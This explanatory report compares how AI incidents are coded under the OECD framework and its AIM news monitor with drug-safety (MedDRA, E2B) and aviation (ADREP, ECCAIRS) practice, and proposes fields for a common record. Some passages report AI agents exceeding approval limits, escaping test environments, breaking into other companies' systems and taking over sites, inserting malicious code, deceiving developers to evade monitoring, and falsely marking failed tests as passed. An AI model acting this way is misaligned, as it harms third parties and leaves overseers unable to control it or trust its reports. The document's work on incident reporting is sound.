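| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Someone trusted the system too much, or misused it | A physician accepts a wrong treatment; someone uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
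| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law | A system violates data protection rules |

The code "Overreliance and intentional misuse" covers two different problems, and the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a case of each. Fraudsters used deepfake videos to convince a woman that she was in touch with Brad Pitt, and she gave them €830,000. In the United States, an Atlanta man spent ten days in jail after a faulty facial recognition match linked him to the theft of a handbag in Louisiana. The fraudsters intentionally misused AI that did what they wanted, whereas the arrest suggests that investigators relied too heavily on a system that was wrong. A government that saw only a rising number of cases under this code would not know whether to pursue fraudsters or retrain its police.

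Criterion 13, the checkbox for unintended or wrongful use, would often separate the two, but it is optional, so an empty box can mean either that nobody misused the system or that the submitter skipped the question. Splitting the code in two is safer, and the coder can use the verbatim text to choose between them. Overreliance would still overlap with human error, because the OECD's examples of error include an operator misinterpreting the AI's recommendations.

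*Autonomy* has four levels. A "no-action" system only supports a human. A "low-action" system has a human in the loop, who approves what it does. A "medium-action" system has a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. A "high-action" system operates with the human out of the loop.

The criterion concerns the system's *maximum* autonomy, which is ambiguous when a system exceeds its permissions. If an AI agent was supposed to wait for approval but went ahead without it, one coder could enter "low-action" based on how the developer designed it, and another could enter "high-action" based on how it behaved. The common record should have separate fields for the autonomy the developer intended and the autonomy the system showed.

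### What a complete report can leave out

A report meets the OECD's requirements once it covers the seven mandatory criteria. The date, the country, the system's name and its developer are optional, although analysts depend on them to combine reports.

The warehouse robot from the first section broke a worker's arm, which led to one report in North and another in South. Each report could be complete with only the title "Worker injured by robot", a short description, the severity "incident" and the harm type "physical". If the reports gave no date, country or manufacturer, an analyst might be unable to tell whether they described one accident or two.

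The OECD's choice makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in. Someone harmed by a chatbot may not know which company developed the model, and might give up on a form that required an answer. Developers know these things about their own systems, so a database of reports filed under AI laws can make all four fields mandatory and lose very few reports.

Some of the mandatory criteria require information too early. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the Commission's template leaves definitive root causes to the final report, while the OECD's framework has detailed causal categories from the outset. A developer that has to report to New York within 72 hours may not yet know how its system contributed, and the OECD's list has no code for "not yet known", only a catch-all "other". The framework also has no field to show whether a report is initial or final.

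For Californian reports, a coder would also have to infer the mandatory severity and harm type from the description.

### Events that have no code

Some of the most worrying events reported by frontier developers would fit none of the codes well.

| Event | Closest OECD codes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Relation "other"; harm type "economic or property" | The model was the target of the incident, not its cause |
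| An AI agent escapes its operator's control and injures someone | "Direct cause"; "physical"; "high-action" autonomy | The loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | "Hazard" or "serious hazard"; the harm that could have followed | The deception |
| A model causes harm while only its developer's own staff are using it | Business function "research and development"; "narrow deployment" | The use was purely internal |

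These codes record an agent that escaped and hurt someone the same way as a self-driving car that misread a road sign. The description would preserve the difference, but nobody could count escapes without reading every report. The code "other" would not help much, because theft of model weights would then share a code with anything else the OECD had not foreseen.

Such events are already happening. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, Zaheed Kara notes that AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and have tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Kara recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If legislators adopt this recommendation, authorities will receive many more reports for which the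 OECD's lists have no specific code.

The break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models is an example. AIM's record, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers both that attack and the agents' takeover of a German programming site. Its machine-written text classes the events as an incident because the agents' "malfunction and misuse" directly led to harm. The summary mentions the agents' escape, but none of the OECD's search filters has an option for loss of control. A researcher looking for every escape in the database would have to search by keyword and could miss summaries that used different words.

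### How far national additions can help

Perset and colleagues meant the framework to complement national forms, and they say authorities may make more criteria mandatory. They expect some authorities to want extra guidelines for reporters with privileged access, who can say more about causes and remedies. They also think any remaining differences between countries' reports are worth studying because they indicate how each country perceives incidents.

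This is a good answer to the complaint about optional fields, since an authority can require a date without making its reports any harder to compare. New codes are riskier. If California added "loss of control" while the EU added "unauthorised autonomous action", each would have better records of its own, but an analyst would need another crosswalk to combine them. Authorities should therefore agree on additions together. Apart from the fields already described for the reporting regime, the legal trigger, the dates and the report's status, the most useful would be:

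- separate identifiers for the event and for each report about it;
- the answers "not asked" and "not yet known" in every code list;
- codes for theft of weights, loss of control, deception of the developer and internal use.

An analyst can add these without changing the 29 criteria, so the records will still work with anything else that follows the OECD's format.

### The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

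AIM is the main place where the OECD applies the framework, but so far only to news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains the process, which has run in this form since November 2024:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI.
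2. Language models from OpenAI classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. A small model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, checks the rest.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the majority prevails. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and assigns codes such as harm type, severity and country, using three articles from different outlets.
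5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in AIM, and o3-mini decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The page gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards AIM receives each day, around 10 and an average of 30. Either is far more than any legal reporting regime is likely to receive.

AIM's high volume makes it less accurate. The OECD does not verify the news articles and warns that AIM may contain errors. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The September 2026 record of the attack on Hugging Face came well after OpenAI's disclosure in July, so anyone counting incidents from AIM should check for earlier records of the same attack.

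AIM's code lists do not quite match the framework's either, although Perset and colleagues called for tagging news incidents with the same criteria. The lists for tasks and autonomy agree, but these differ:

| Field | Framework | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | One code, with deaths and injuries in an optional field | Separate codes for death and injury |
| Affected stakeholders | No code for women | Includes women |
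| Industry | International Standard Industrial Classification | AIM's own list of 22 industries, plus "other" |
| AI Principles | 14 codes | 10 codes, some of them combined |

Physical harm is easy to recode from AIM to the framework, since death and injury both become "physical". When recoding from the framework to AIM, a coder can choose between death and injury only if the reporter filled in the optional field or said in the description which occurred. The OECD would therefore need a crosswalk to combine its own two sets of records.

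The OECD's *AI Incidents* page presents AIM as a "reality check" on the definitions and the framework. AIM tests whether a language model can apply the codes to news stories, but it cannot test whether developers would understand the questions or choose the same answers. The OECD also expects news reports to cover only a small share of incidents.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. None of these themes is a code in the framework, though an analyst could approximate some by combining codes, such as "children" with "content generation".

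### Who uses the framework

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting people submit incidents to AIM directly. In September 2025 it described this open submission process as "currently being developed", and its methodology page still had the same wording in December 2026. An audit of AI reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026) gives the addresses of submission forms at MITRE and 0DIN, but its OECD entry, from July 2025, links only to the report on the framework.

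Perset and colleagues also encouraged national authorities to try the framework. Published results of such trials are hard to find, as are official forms that follow the 29 criteria. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists the framework as active but non-binding.

The four co-chairs of the OECD's expert group included Irina Orssich of the European Commission and two American officials, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. Yet in its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission states only that it seeks alignment with the OECD's work, and the American state laws require much less information than the framework does.

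The OECD's definitions are more widely used than its record format. For example, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses the OECD's definition of a serious incident to decide which national provisions count as incident reporting. India has five such provisions, the most of any surveyed jurisdiction outside the EU, and Israel has three. Countries without a reporting rule could base their first forms on the 29 criteria and avoid much of the recoding that the EU and the American states now need.

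## How drug safety codes reports from many countries with MedDRA

The OECD's code lists have little history of official use, but drug regulators have shared a much larger set, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), since 1999. MedDRA lists terms for *adverse events*, the medical problems people experience while taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused them. Regulators and companies use it to turn reports from patients, doctors and clinical trials into records they can count together.

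Before MedDRA, companies chose among several dictionaries, including the World Health Organization's WHO-ART, the thesaurus COSTART and the International Classification of Diseases. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review by Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), reports that companies often customised a dictionary for a single trial. The choice of dictionary could change how safe a drug looked. In one study covered by the review, Brown and colleagues coded the same trial twice, using 169 different codes in COSTART and 267 in MedDRA. The list of the ten most common adverse events also changed substantially, so two companies with identical results could have shown a regulator different lists.

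Industry and regulators developed MedDRA in 1994, at first so that compancould submit data electronically in a standard form. Its maintenance organisation published the first release in March 1999, and regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States adopted it, according to three of the organisation's staff (O’Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025, *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*).

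### From a patient's words to an organ class

MedDRA has five levels. The table shows an invented complaint at each level, using the chain of terms in Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* The counts come from the US National Library of Medicine's copy of version 26.1, released in September 2023.

| Level | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | | "felt queasy an hour after each tablet" |
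| Lowest level term | 78,283 | Queasy |
| Preferred term | 26,180 | Nausea |
| High level term | 1,737 | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| High level group term | 337 | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| System organ class | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the other four levels follow automatically. Most of the growth is in the lower levels, and the upper levels hardly change. Version 29.0, released in March 2026, added one high level term and no group terms or organ classes, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub. The number of preferred terms rose by 44% in the fifteen years from version 11.1, which had 18,209, to version 26.1.

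The lowest level is so large because it contains the many ways people describe the same problem. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of entry. "Joint inflammation" is a synonym of the preferred term "Arthritis", and "Tongue biopsy" is "Biopsy tongue" in a different word order. "Bilateral otitis externa", an infection of both outer ears, is a *quasi-synonym* of "Otitis externa", which means that MedDRA treats the two as equivalent although the first is more specific.

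Some meaning is lost when a lowest level term is only a quasi-synonym of its preferred term. Nadkarni and Darer (2010) point out in *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED* that the lowest level term "diphtheritic myocarditis" describes an inflammation of the heart but belongs to the preferred term "Diphtheria". The public files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave only preferred terms, so a researcher searching them for heart damage would have missed the case.

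### Rules that keep the code close to the report

Some conditions belong in two organ classes. Tuberculosis of the spine, for example, is both an infection and a spinal disorder. MedDRA gives each preferred term one primary path to an organ class and, where needed, secondary paths to others. Standard tables use only the primary path, so each event appears once in the total. Searches can also follow the secondary paths.

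The maintainers choose the primary path, and users cannot change it. This keeps tables comparable, though the choice does not suit every study. Schroll and colleagues report that researchers on one HIV trial wrote their own rules for choosing the most relevant organ class and changed 23% of the primary classes. An AI code list could also have primary and secondary codes. If a hiring system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, "rights violation" could be the primary code, used for totals, and "economic harm" a secondary code, used for searches.

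MedDRA also has a manual for coders, which advises them not to diagnose from reported symptoms. If a report mentions fever, cough and chest pain, the coder enters those symptoms, not "pneumonia". The coder has never met the patient, and later users would think the doctor had reported the diagnosis.

The manual applies the same principle to self-harm. For "cut her own wrist", the coder enters a self-inflicted laceration, and enters a suicide attempt only if the report clearly states that the purpose was suicide. An intentional overdose counts as an overdose. Schroll and colleagues object that this makes suicide attempts much harder to detect in drug trials.

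Both sides have a point, because the rule prevents coders from inventing facts but leaves related cases under different codes. The same problem would arise with AI. If a developer reported that a model marked a failed test as passed, a coder following MedDRA's principle would enter "false report by the model" rather than "deception", since the model may have made a mistake. Anyone looking for deception would have to search under both codes.

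Reviewers can check the codes against the original wording of the reports. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, the sponsor coded some cases of suicidal tendencies as "emotional lability" and others as aggression or worsening depression. Outside experts and the FDA discovered this only by examining the individual cases. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* (2019) reports that in nine trials of another antidepressant, duloxetine, the coded tables and the written narratives suggested different numbers of suicide-related events. The researchers who compared them found the narratives more informative.

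### The message format and the dictionary

MedDRA supplies terms but does not determine what a report contains. That is the job of a separate standard, E2B, from the same international body that owns MedDRA, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). E2B defines the fields of an electronic report about one patient. For each reaction, the current edition has separate fields for:

- the reporter's own words, in the original language, and a translation;
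- the MedDRA version and the numeric code of the lowest level term;
- the reasons the reaction counts as serious, such as death or a stay in hospital;
- the dates and the outcome.

The message has a separate part for the suspected drug, so "nausea" has the same code whichever drug the patient was taking, and whether the patient recovered in an hour or went to hospital.

This separation lets the ICH revise the terms without redesigning the message. HL7, a standards organisation for health data, also lists MedDRA as an outside code system in its own terminology. The message format can also change while the terms stay the same. For example, software from the EU-funded project WEB-RADR 2 could output reports in either of two editions of E2B, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The OECD's framework puts its 29 criteria and their code lists in one document, but an authority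 that adopted it could still keep the form stable and update the code lists separately and more often.

### Dated versions

A new version of MedDRA comes out every 1 March and 1 September. Users propose changes, and medical reviewers decide on them. For version 29.0, the maintainers processed 1,380 requests and approved 1,042.

MedDRA's six-month update cycle can be too slow. Version 23.0 was released on 1 March 2020 without any terms for COVID-19, so the maintainers issued a special release in April with 68 new ones. O'Hare and colleagues acknowledge that some national authorities were slow to adopt the updated terms. During such a delay, two countries can code the same illness differently even though both use MedDRA. In its *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated March 2026), the Danish Medicines Agency asks everyone who exchanges reports to coordinate the date they switch versions.

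New versions of MedDRA can also change old results. Schroll and colleagues review a study in which Toneatti and colleagues updated a list of 436 lowest level terms from version 5.0 to 6.1. The preferred term, the organ class or both changed for 38 of them (9%). The FDA warns users of its drug-label search that results can shift as terms move between levels. A rise in some adverse event from one year to the next may therefore come from a change in the dictionary. An analyst can test for this by recoding both years in the same version, but only if each record includes its version number.

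MedDRA keeps terms that fall out of use, so a reader can still look up a code from an old report. The National Library of Medicine counts 9,309 "non-current" lowest level terms and 78,283 current ones.

### How often coders choose different terms

Many decisions depend on MedDRA codes, but researchers have rarely tested whether coders agree on them. Schroll and colleagues screened 520 studies and found only one that measured agreement, by Toneatti and colleagues in 2005. Two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 adverse events from a clinical trial. They chose different preferred terms for 32 events, or 12%. Higher in the hierarchy, they differed on only about 5%, because many of the conflicting terms belonged to the same broader group.

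Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. A medical committee found errors in 8% of the codes the coders had considered easy. When the team extended the work to 1,640 events, about 10% of the codes were inaccurate.

A later paper, *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* (2018), reports a more favourable figure, but from a different kind of test. An FDA reviewer checked codes already assigned to patients' own descriptions of their health and judged 3,140 of 3,234 (97%) appropriate, even though the descriptions included phrases such as "just didn't feel right". But the reviewer could see the existing code, and accepting a reasonable code is easier than arriving at the same one independently. The analysis also left out 95 descriptions that were impossible to assess.

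Reports from routine practice vary more widely. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* (2026) examined a standard group of terms for a family of lung diseases in reports on five drugs. Terms that named such a disease made up only 34.5% to 41.8% of the codes, depending on the drug. Others were as vague as "pulmonary toxicity". Coding varied over time, between countries and between types of reporter. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between patients or in how much their doctors knew, so it is not a measure of coder error.

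The fall in disagreement from 12% to 5% is the most useful result for AI incidents. Even when two coders choose different narrow codes, a table of broad codes may still be reliable, and analysts can store the narrow codes without publishing counts of them.

### How grouping changes what a count reveals

Precise terms preserve meaning but can hide a pattern. Suppose 200 people take a new drug and 200 take a placebo. Eleven people on the drug sleep badly, compared with three on the placebo. Investigators describe the problem in different ways, and the coders record it accurately:

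| Preferred term | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 4 | 1 |
| Initial insomnia | 4 | 1 |
| Middle insomnia | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 11 | 3 |

Chance could easily explain any of the first three rows, but it is a less convincing explanation for the last. The example uses real terms with invented numbers, and the FDA was worried enough about this problem to build its own groups of terms (Proestel, Popat and colleagues (2025), in *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*). Some problems have many more terms. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (2019) counts 27 for bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

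Moving up a level in MedDRA does not always bring related terms together. "Lethargy", "Listless" and "Fatigue" belong to three different organ classes, so no level of the hierarchy puts them in the same group. The terms for abdominal pain are split between two high level terms, one of which also contains "Hiccups" and "Breath odour". The hierarchy groups some terms by anatomy and others by cause or function, and a safety question may involve terms from all of these groups.

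MedDRA addresses this with the *standardised query*, a list of preferred terms that bear on one medical question, drawn from anywhere in the hierarchy. Most contain about 50 to 200 terms, according to *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses* (2017). Many have a narrow version, with terms that almost certainly indicate the condition, and a broad version, which adds terms that only suggest it. In the FDA's own group of terms for depression, "Major depression" is narrow, while "Crying" and "Apathy" are broad. A query leaves the stored codes unchanged, so analysts can regroup the same reports for each new question.

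More than 80 FDA reviewers helped build the agency's 104 groups. The FDA tested the groups on data from 459 late-stage trials, using drugs already known to cause the reaction in question. A group passed if the reaction was more common among people taking the drug than among those in the comparison arm. The pass rate was 93% for narrow groups and 94% for broad ones. This is a fairly easy test, since a useless group would pass about half the time by chance. The test also did not compare the groups with individual terms, so it cannot show how many extra problems grouping finds.

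Other evidence on that point is mixed. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* (2020) reports that grouping can increase the number of signals (possible links between a drug and a harm) but does not necessarily reveal them earlier. It suggests that its groups may have been too large.

People can also disagree about what belongs in a group. MedDRA's standard query for acute pancreatitis leaves out cases that doctors attribute to alcohol, because it excludes terms presumed to be unrelated to drugs. The FDA's group includes them, partly because the doctor may be wrong about the cause. Analysts of AI incidents face the same choice. If they left out every case that a developer blamed on user error, they would find it harder to spot a design that encourages such errors.

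Organisations had been combining MedDRA terms for drug labels in different ways, so an international working group published common principles for grouping them in 2024, according to CIOMS (2026), the medical-sciences council that convened the group. Regulators and companies had begun sharing the terms twenty-five years earlier.

### Converting old codes: WHO-ART to MedDRA

The move from WHO-ART to MedDRA was a crosswalk from a smaller list to a larger one. Brown found that 315 of WHO-ART's preferred terms, about a sixth of the total, corresponded to 943 preferred terms in MedDRA, an average of three for each old term. A coder could not choose among them from the old code alone, so a precise conversion required the original report.

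Even when coded from the original text, the same report could have different meanings in WHO-ART and MedDRA. White and colleagues took 204 reports on two marketed drugs and coded the same words in both dictionaries. They rated 32 of the pairs (16%) as medically different. In 13 cases, the WHO-ART code appeared on the drug's label as a known side effect and the MedDRA code did not. This can have legal consequences because a serious reaction that is not on the label may require an urgent report.

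Conversion can still be worth the effort. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) describes recoding events from many statin trials, which had used numerous coding formats, into MedDRA so that any type of event could be analysed across all the trials.

### Maps between MedDRA and SNOMED CT

Hospitals often use another vocabulary, SNOMED CT, which has more than 300,000 concepts for patients' records. Its owner, SNOMED International, and the ICH publish maps between SNOMED CT and MedDRA in both directions. According to the *SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package Release Notes* (2025), the map into MedDRA is used to turn hospital records into reports for regulators, and the map into SNOMED CT is used to bring warnings from drug labels into the software that doctors use when prescribing.

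The maps between MedDRA and SNOMED CT cover only part of each vocabulary. The project team evaluated just under 7,500 MedDRA terms that appear often in European and British safety databases, and two people reviewed each match independently. Each release lists the versions of both vocabularies that it connects. Between the 2025 and 2026 releases, the maintainers added or updated 99 records in the map to SNOMED CT and 312 in the map to MedDRA, and withdrew 19 from each (SNOMED International's *Traceability matrix* (2026)).

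Three studies show how far such maps get on real reports:

| Study | Terms | Matched by an existing map | Matched after expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | 827 terms from 5,792 hospital reports in Canada | 63% | 98% |
| Nadkarni and Darer | 2,871 terms that cover 95% of the FDA's adverse event records | 78% | 98% |
| *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* | Reactions in FDA reports | 80% | Not attempted |

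In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, Lau, Bird and colleagues first used the official map. Two pharmacists then independently searched for the missing terms and settled their differences through discussion. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but these were short, clean terms, and coders who work from a full incident report have more to interpret.

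The team labelled each match as equivalent, broader, narrower or inexact. "Heart attack" is equivalent to "myocardial infarction", but "acute myocardial infarction" is narrower, so a coder who used it would add a detail that nobody had reported. In the final list, 96% of the matches were equivalent.

Nadkarni and Darer examined 645 common terms that had no existing match. For 195 of them, SNOMED CT had a single equivalent that earlier mapping had missed. Another 404 required a combination of two or three concepts, such as an organism and "infection". The remaining 46 could not be expressed in SNOMED CT, and many of these described problems other than illness, such as prescribing errors, leaking devices and counterfeit products. Their 98% therefore includes many combinations, which are harder to count than single codes. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* (2016) also found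 that match rates vary by field, with the same conversion matching 80% of reactions but only 64% of the conditions for which patients took the drug.

Catch-all terms were another obstacle, because the meaning of "not elsewhere classified" depends on the other categories in the list and changes whenever someone adds one. The "other" codes in the OECD's framework have the same weakness. A crosswalk should never match "other" in one scheme to "other" in another unless someone has checked the verbatim text.

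### How far AI incident reporting can follow MedDRA

MedDRA mainly describes effects on the human body, and anatomy provides most of its structure, though the list from Australia's regulator, the TGA, also includes organ classes for social circumstances and product issues. Doctors in every country work with the same organs, and they had names for most of what goes wrong with them long before MedDRA existed. But AI incidents can involve a lost job, a stolen model or a flooded town, and no established science supplies a list of these effects. An AI taxonomy would have to begin with negotiated categories, and some of them would probably need replacing within a few years.

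For injuries and illness, an AI database could borrow MedDRA's terms. These terms would distinguish the two dosing assistants from the first section, because MedDRA has terms for medication errors that someone intercepted before they reached the patient. They would not show that an AI system recommended the dose, so the record would need a separate field for that.

The small number of AI incident reports is a bigger obstacle. The FDA data that Nadkarni and Darer used covered less than a year and had 1.19 million records spread over 10,304 preferred terms, or about 115 per term on average. At that ratio, 200 AI incident reports would support fewer than two codes. An AI authority can accept much smaller groups than the FDA, but even with only 50 harm codes it would average four reports per code. A short list of broad codes is a better start, and coders can use the verbatim text to divide a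 code once it has enough reports.

The two fields also differ in what counts as one case. An E2B report concerns one patient, so a thousand patients with nausea normally mean a thousand reports, whereas one faulty hiring system can reject a thousand applicants and produce a single report. A count of AI reports by harm code would give that report the same weight as a report of one person's broken arm, unless the record also included the number of people affected.

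Finally, MedDRA codes mostly record what happened to the patient rather than why. A drug safety report names the suspected product, and regulators can act on a pattern of liver damage before anyone knows how the drug causes it. The product's name is less informative for an AI incident, because the same model can run a chatbot, a hiring tool and a warehouse robot, and may fail differently in each. To prevent a recurrence, an authority needs to know whether the fault came from the model, the software around it or the people using it, so an AI database needs codes for causes as well as effects.

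## How aviation and medical devices code events, causes and consequences separately

Aviation authorities and medical device regulators record causes and effects separately. An accident record has one set of codes for what happened, another for why, and others for injuries and damage. The aviation codes come mainly from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. Its Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP) has a taxonomy and a database to which countries send their records.

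### An accident as a sequence of events

In aviation, an *occurrence* is any accident or incident. Each occurrence in ADREP has a *class*, which reflects its severity, and one or more *categories*, which give its type. ICAO's training slides, *Taxonomy / Using E2* (2026), list three classes: accident, serious incident and incident.

These terms are easy to confuse with those in AI laws. An aviation "serious incident" is one that very nearly became an accident, so it may involve no harm. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" normally requires actual harm. The OECD's "serious hazard" is closer to the aviation term.

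Most of the detail is in the *events*, which coders choose from a list and enter in the order they happened. Each event can have:

- a *phase*, such as taxi, takeoff or landing;
- *descriptive factors*, which name the thing involved, such as a runway light, and how it was involved;
- *explanatory factors*, which mostly concern people: how they worked with equipment, procedures, their surroundings and each other, and which person or organisation the factor relates to.

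The event list has four levels, and coders can stop at any of them (ICAO's *ECCAIRS 4.2.8*). If a report mentions a security problem at an airport without specifying whether it was sabotage or unlawful entry, the coder enters the broader term "aerodrome security".

The Network of Analysts' *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022), written for European authorities, illustrates how to code a full sequence of events with a pilot who has to abandon a landing because another aircraft has entered the runway by mistake. The record should contain at least four events: call sign confusion, a deviation from the taxi clearance, a runway incursion and a go-around (the abandoned landing). If the coder entered only the go-around, anyone studying call sign confusion would miss the case.

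The order of events can be as important as the events themselves. *ECCAIRS Coding Guide* (Krastins, 2010), a checklist for the European aviation safety agency EASA, describes an aircraft found beside a runway with broken landing gear. The gear may have broken first and sent the aircraft off the runway, or broken afterwards on the rough ground. If coders do not know what led to a crash, they enter an "unknown" event before it. This marks the gap in the record, and an investigator can fill it later.

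### The short list of occurrence categories

ADREP's list of events is too detailed for a summary table, so ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of officials and industry leaders, set up a Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT) to maintain a shorter list. CICTT's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) has 36 categories, including bird strikes, icing, runway incursions and loss of control in flight.

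Coders assign each occurrence to every category that applies. If an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, the occurrence belongs in both categories. The category totals can therefore add up to more than the number of occurrences, so a published table also needs to show the number of distinct occurrences.

Each category has usage notes, which can change a count considerably. If a mechanical failure makes an aircraft uncontrollable, the coder enters only the failure. If the crew loses control of an aircraft that was still controllable after the failure, the coder enters both. A total for "loss of control in flight" therefore excludes aircraft that a mechanical failure made uncontrollable. An AI code for loss of control would need a similar note, for example on whether it includes an agent that keeps running only because its off switch has failed.

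CICTT has also split categories. Coders entered bird strikes under "other" until 2008, when the team added a separate category, and it suggests that users recode their older records. Until October 2013, coders put most passenger medical emergencies under "cabin safety events", which inflates that category's older totals.

### Air France 447 coded both ways

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report in July 2012 that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They raised the nose until the wings stalled, did not recognise the stall, and hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot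 disconnected.

As a sequence of events, the accident would look roughly like this (the wording is simplified and does not reproduce ADREP's official terms):

| Event | Phase | Descriptive factor | Explanatory factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed readings become unreliable | En route | Airspeed probes: blocked by ice | |
| Autopilot disconnects | En route | Autopilot: unavailable | |
| Aircraft climbs away from its flight path | En route | Flight controls: excessive nose-up inputs | Pilots: no training for this situation |
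| Aircraft stalls | En route | Angle of the wings to the airflow: too steep | Pilots: did not recognise the stall |
| Aircraft hits the sea | Uncontrolled descent | | |

Under CICTT's list, the same accident needs only two codes, "loss of control in flight" and "icing". The icing category includes ice on sensors, and the usage notes call for both codes when icing is involved in a loss of control. A second coder might add "system or component failure", because the probes stopped working but did not make the aircraft uncontrollable. Both choices are defensible, so coders can disagree even when a list is carefully written.

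The categories are enough for a yearly table of accident types. They would not help an airline find every accident in which pilots lacked training for manual flight, because that lack of training is an explanatory factor rather than an accident type.

In June 2009, much of the record would have been blank because the flight recorders were on the seabed, and search teams did not recover them until May 2011. But the aircraft had sent automatic messages that indicated inconsistent airspeeds. A coder could have entered the class "accident", the 228 deaths, the unreliable airspeed and the impact, with the category "unknown or undetermined", which CICTT allows while more information is pending. Data from the recorders later showed what happened between the unreliable airspeed and the impact, and none of the earlier codes would have been wrong.

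### How the taxonomy became a legal requirement in Europe

CICTT describes its lists as targets for organisations planning new systems, and does not expect anyone to change existing databases immediately. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, which requires organisations and authorities to report safety occurrences in civil aviation, is stricter. Under Article 7, every report must contain a minimum set of information, and the databases that hold the reports must be compatible with the ADREP taxonomy and with ECCAIRS, the software that European authorities use to store and exchange reports. Organisations and authorities must also check that the stored record is consistent with the information first collected.

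Under the Network of Analysts' guidance, there are 15 mandatory fields common to all occurrences, with more for aircraft, airports, air traffic services, damage and injuries. Several of them address problems that also arise with AI reports:

- All reports about one occurrence share a single file number.
- The authority's summary and the reporter's own description are in separate fields, and nobody may remove anything from the reporter's description except personal details.
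- An authority can enter "not determined" as the class until it knows how bad the damage or injuries were.

The mandatory list includes event types but not descriptive or explanatory factors. European records must therefore include what happened, but much of the coding of causes is optional.

Organisations that submit reports do not need the whole taxonomy. ECCAIRS (2015) describes a reduced version for them, with the codes they need to comply with the law and some extra codes that help with analysis. A reduced version makes sense because, as Furuta, Okano and colleagues note, the ADREP taxonomy was meant for trained analysts rather than pilots.

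Poland's civil aviation authority (ULC) has also published a crosswalk from the EU's list of reportable occurrences to the codes. Its *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines* (2024) list the legal wording of each occurrence beside the suggested event type and possible category. An AI authority could do the same for legal triggers. For instance, California's fourth kind of critical safety incident would correspond to a code for deception of the developer. Such a table would give coders in different offices the same starting point, though they would still need to read the description when a trigger is as broad as "serious harm to health".

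### Scoring what could have happened

An occurrence's class mostly reflects its actual outcome, which can be a matter of luck. European authorities therefore also score the risk. SKYbrary's *Regulation 2020/2034 supplementing Regulation 376/2014 as regards risk classification scheme* explains that the European Risk Classification Scheme combines two variables:

- *severity*, the worst likely accident that the occurrence could have led to;
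- *probability*, how close the occurrence came to that accident.

To find the severity, the assessor first decides what type of accident was most likely, such as a mid-air collision, and then estimates how many people could have died, based on the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated areas (EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*).

If two full airliners miss each other by a few metres, the risk score is very high even though nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. If a passenger breaks an ankle on the boarding stairs, the worst likely outcome is far less serious. An authority that counted only injuries would prioritise the broken ankle over the near miss.

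A similar score would help with AI hazards such as the tenfold dose that a nurse caught in time. It would be harder to calculate, because an aircraft has a known number of seats, while a faulty chatbot may have one user or millions. Two assessors could make very different guesses about the worst likely outcome, so a common record should include the assumptions behind each score.

### How complete and consistent aviation records are

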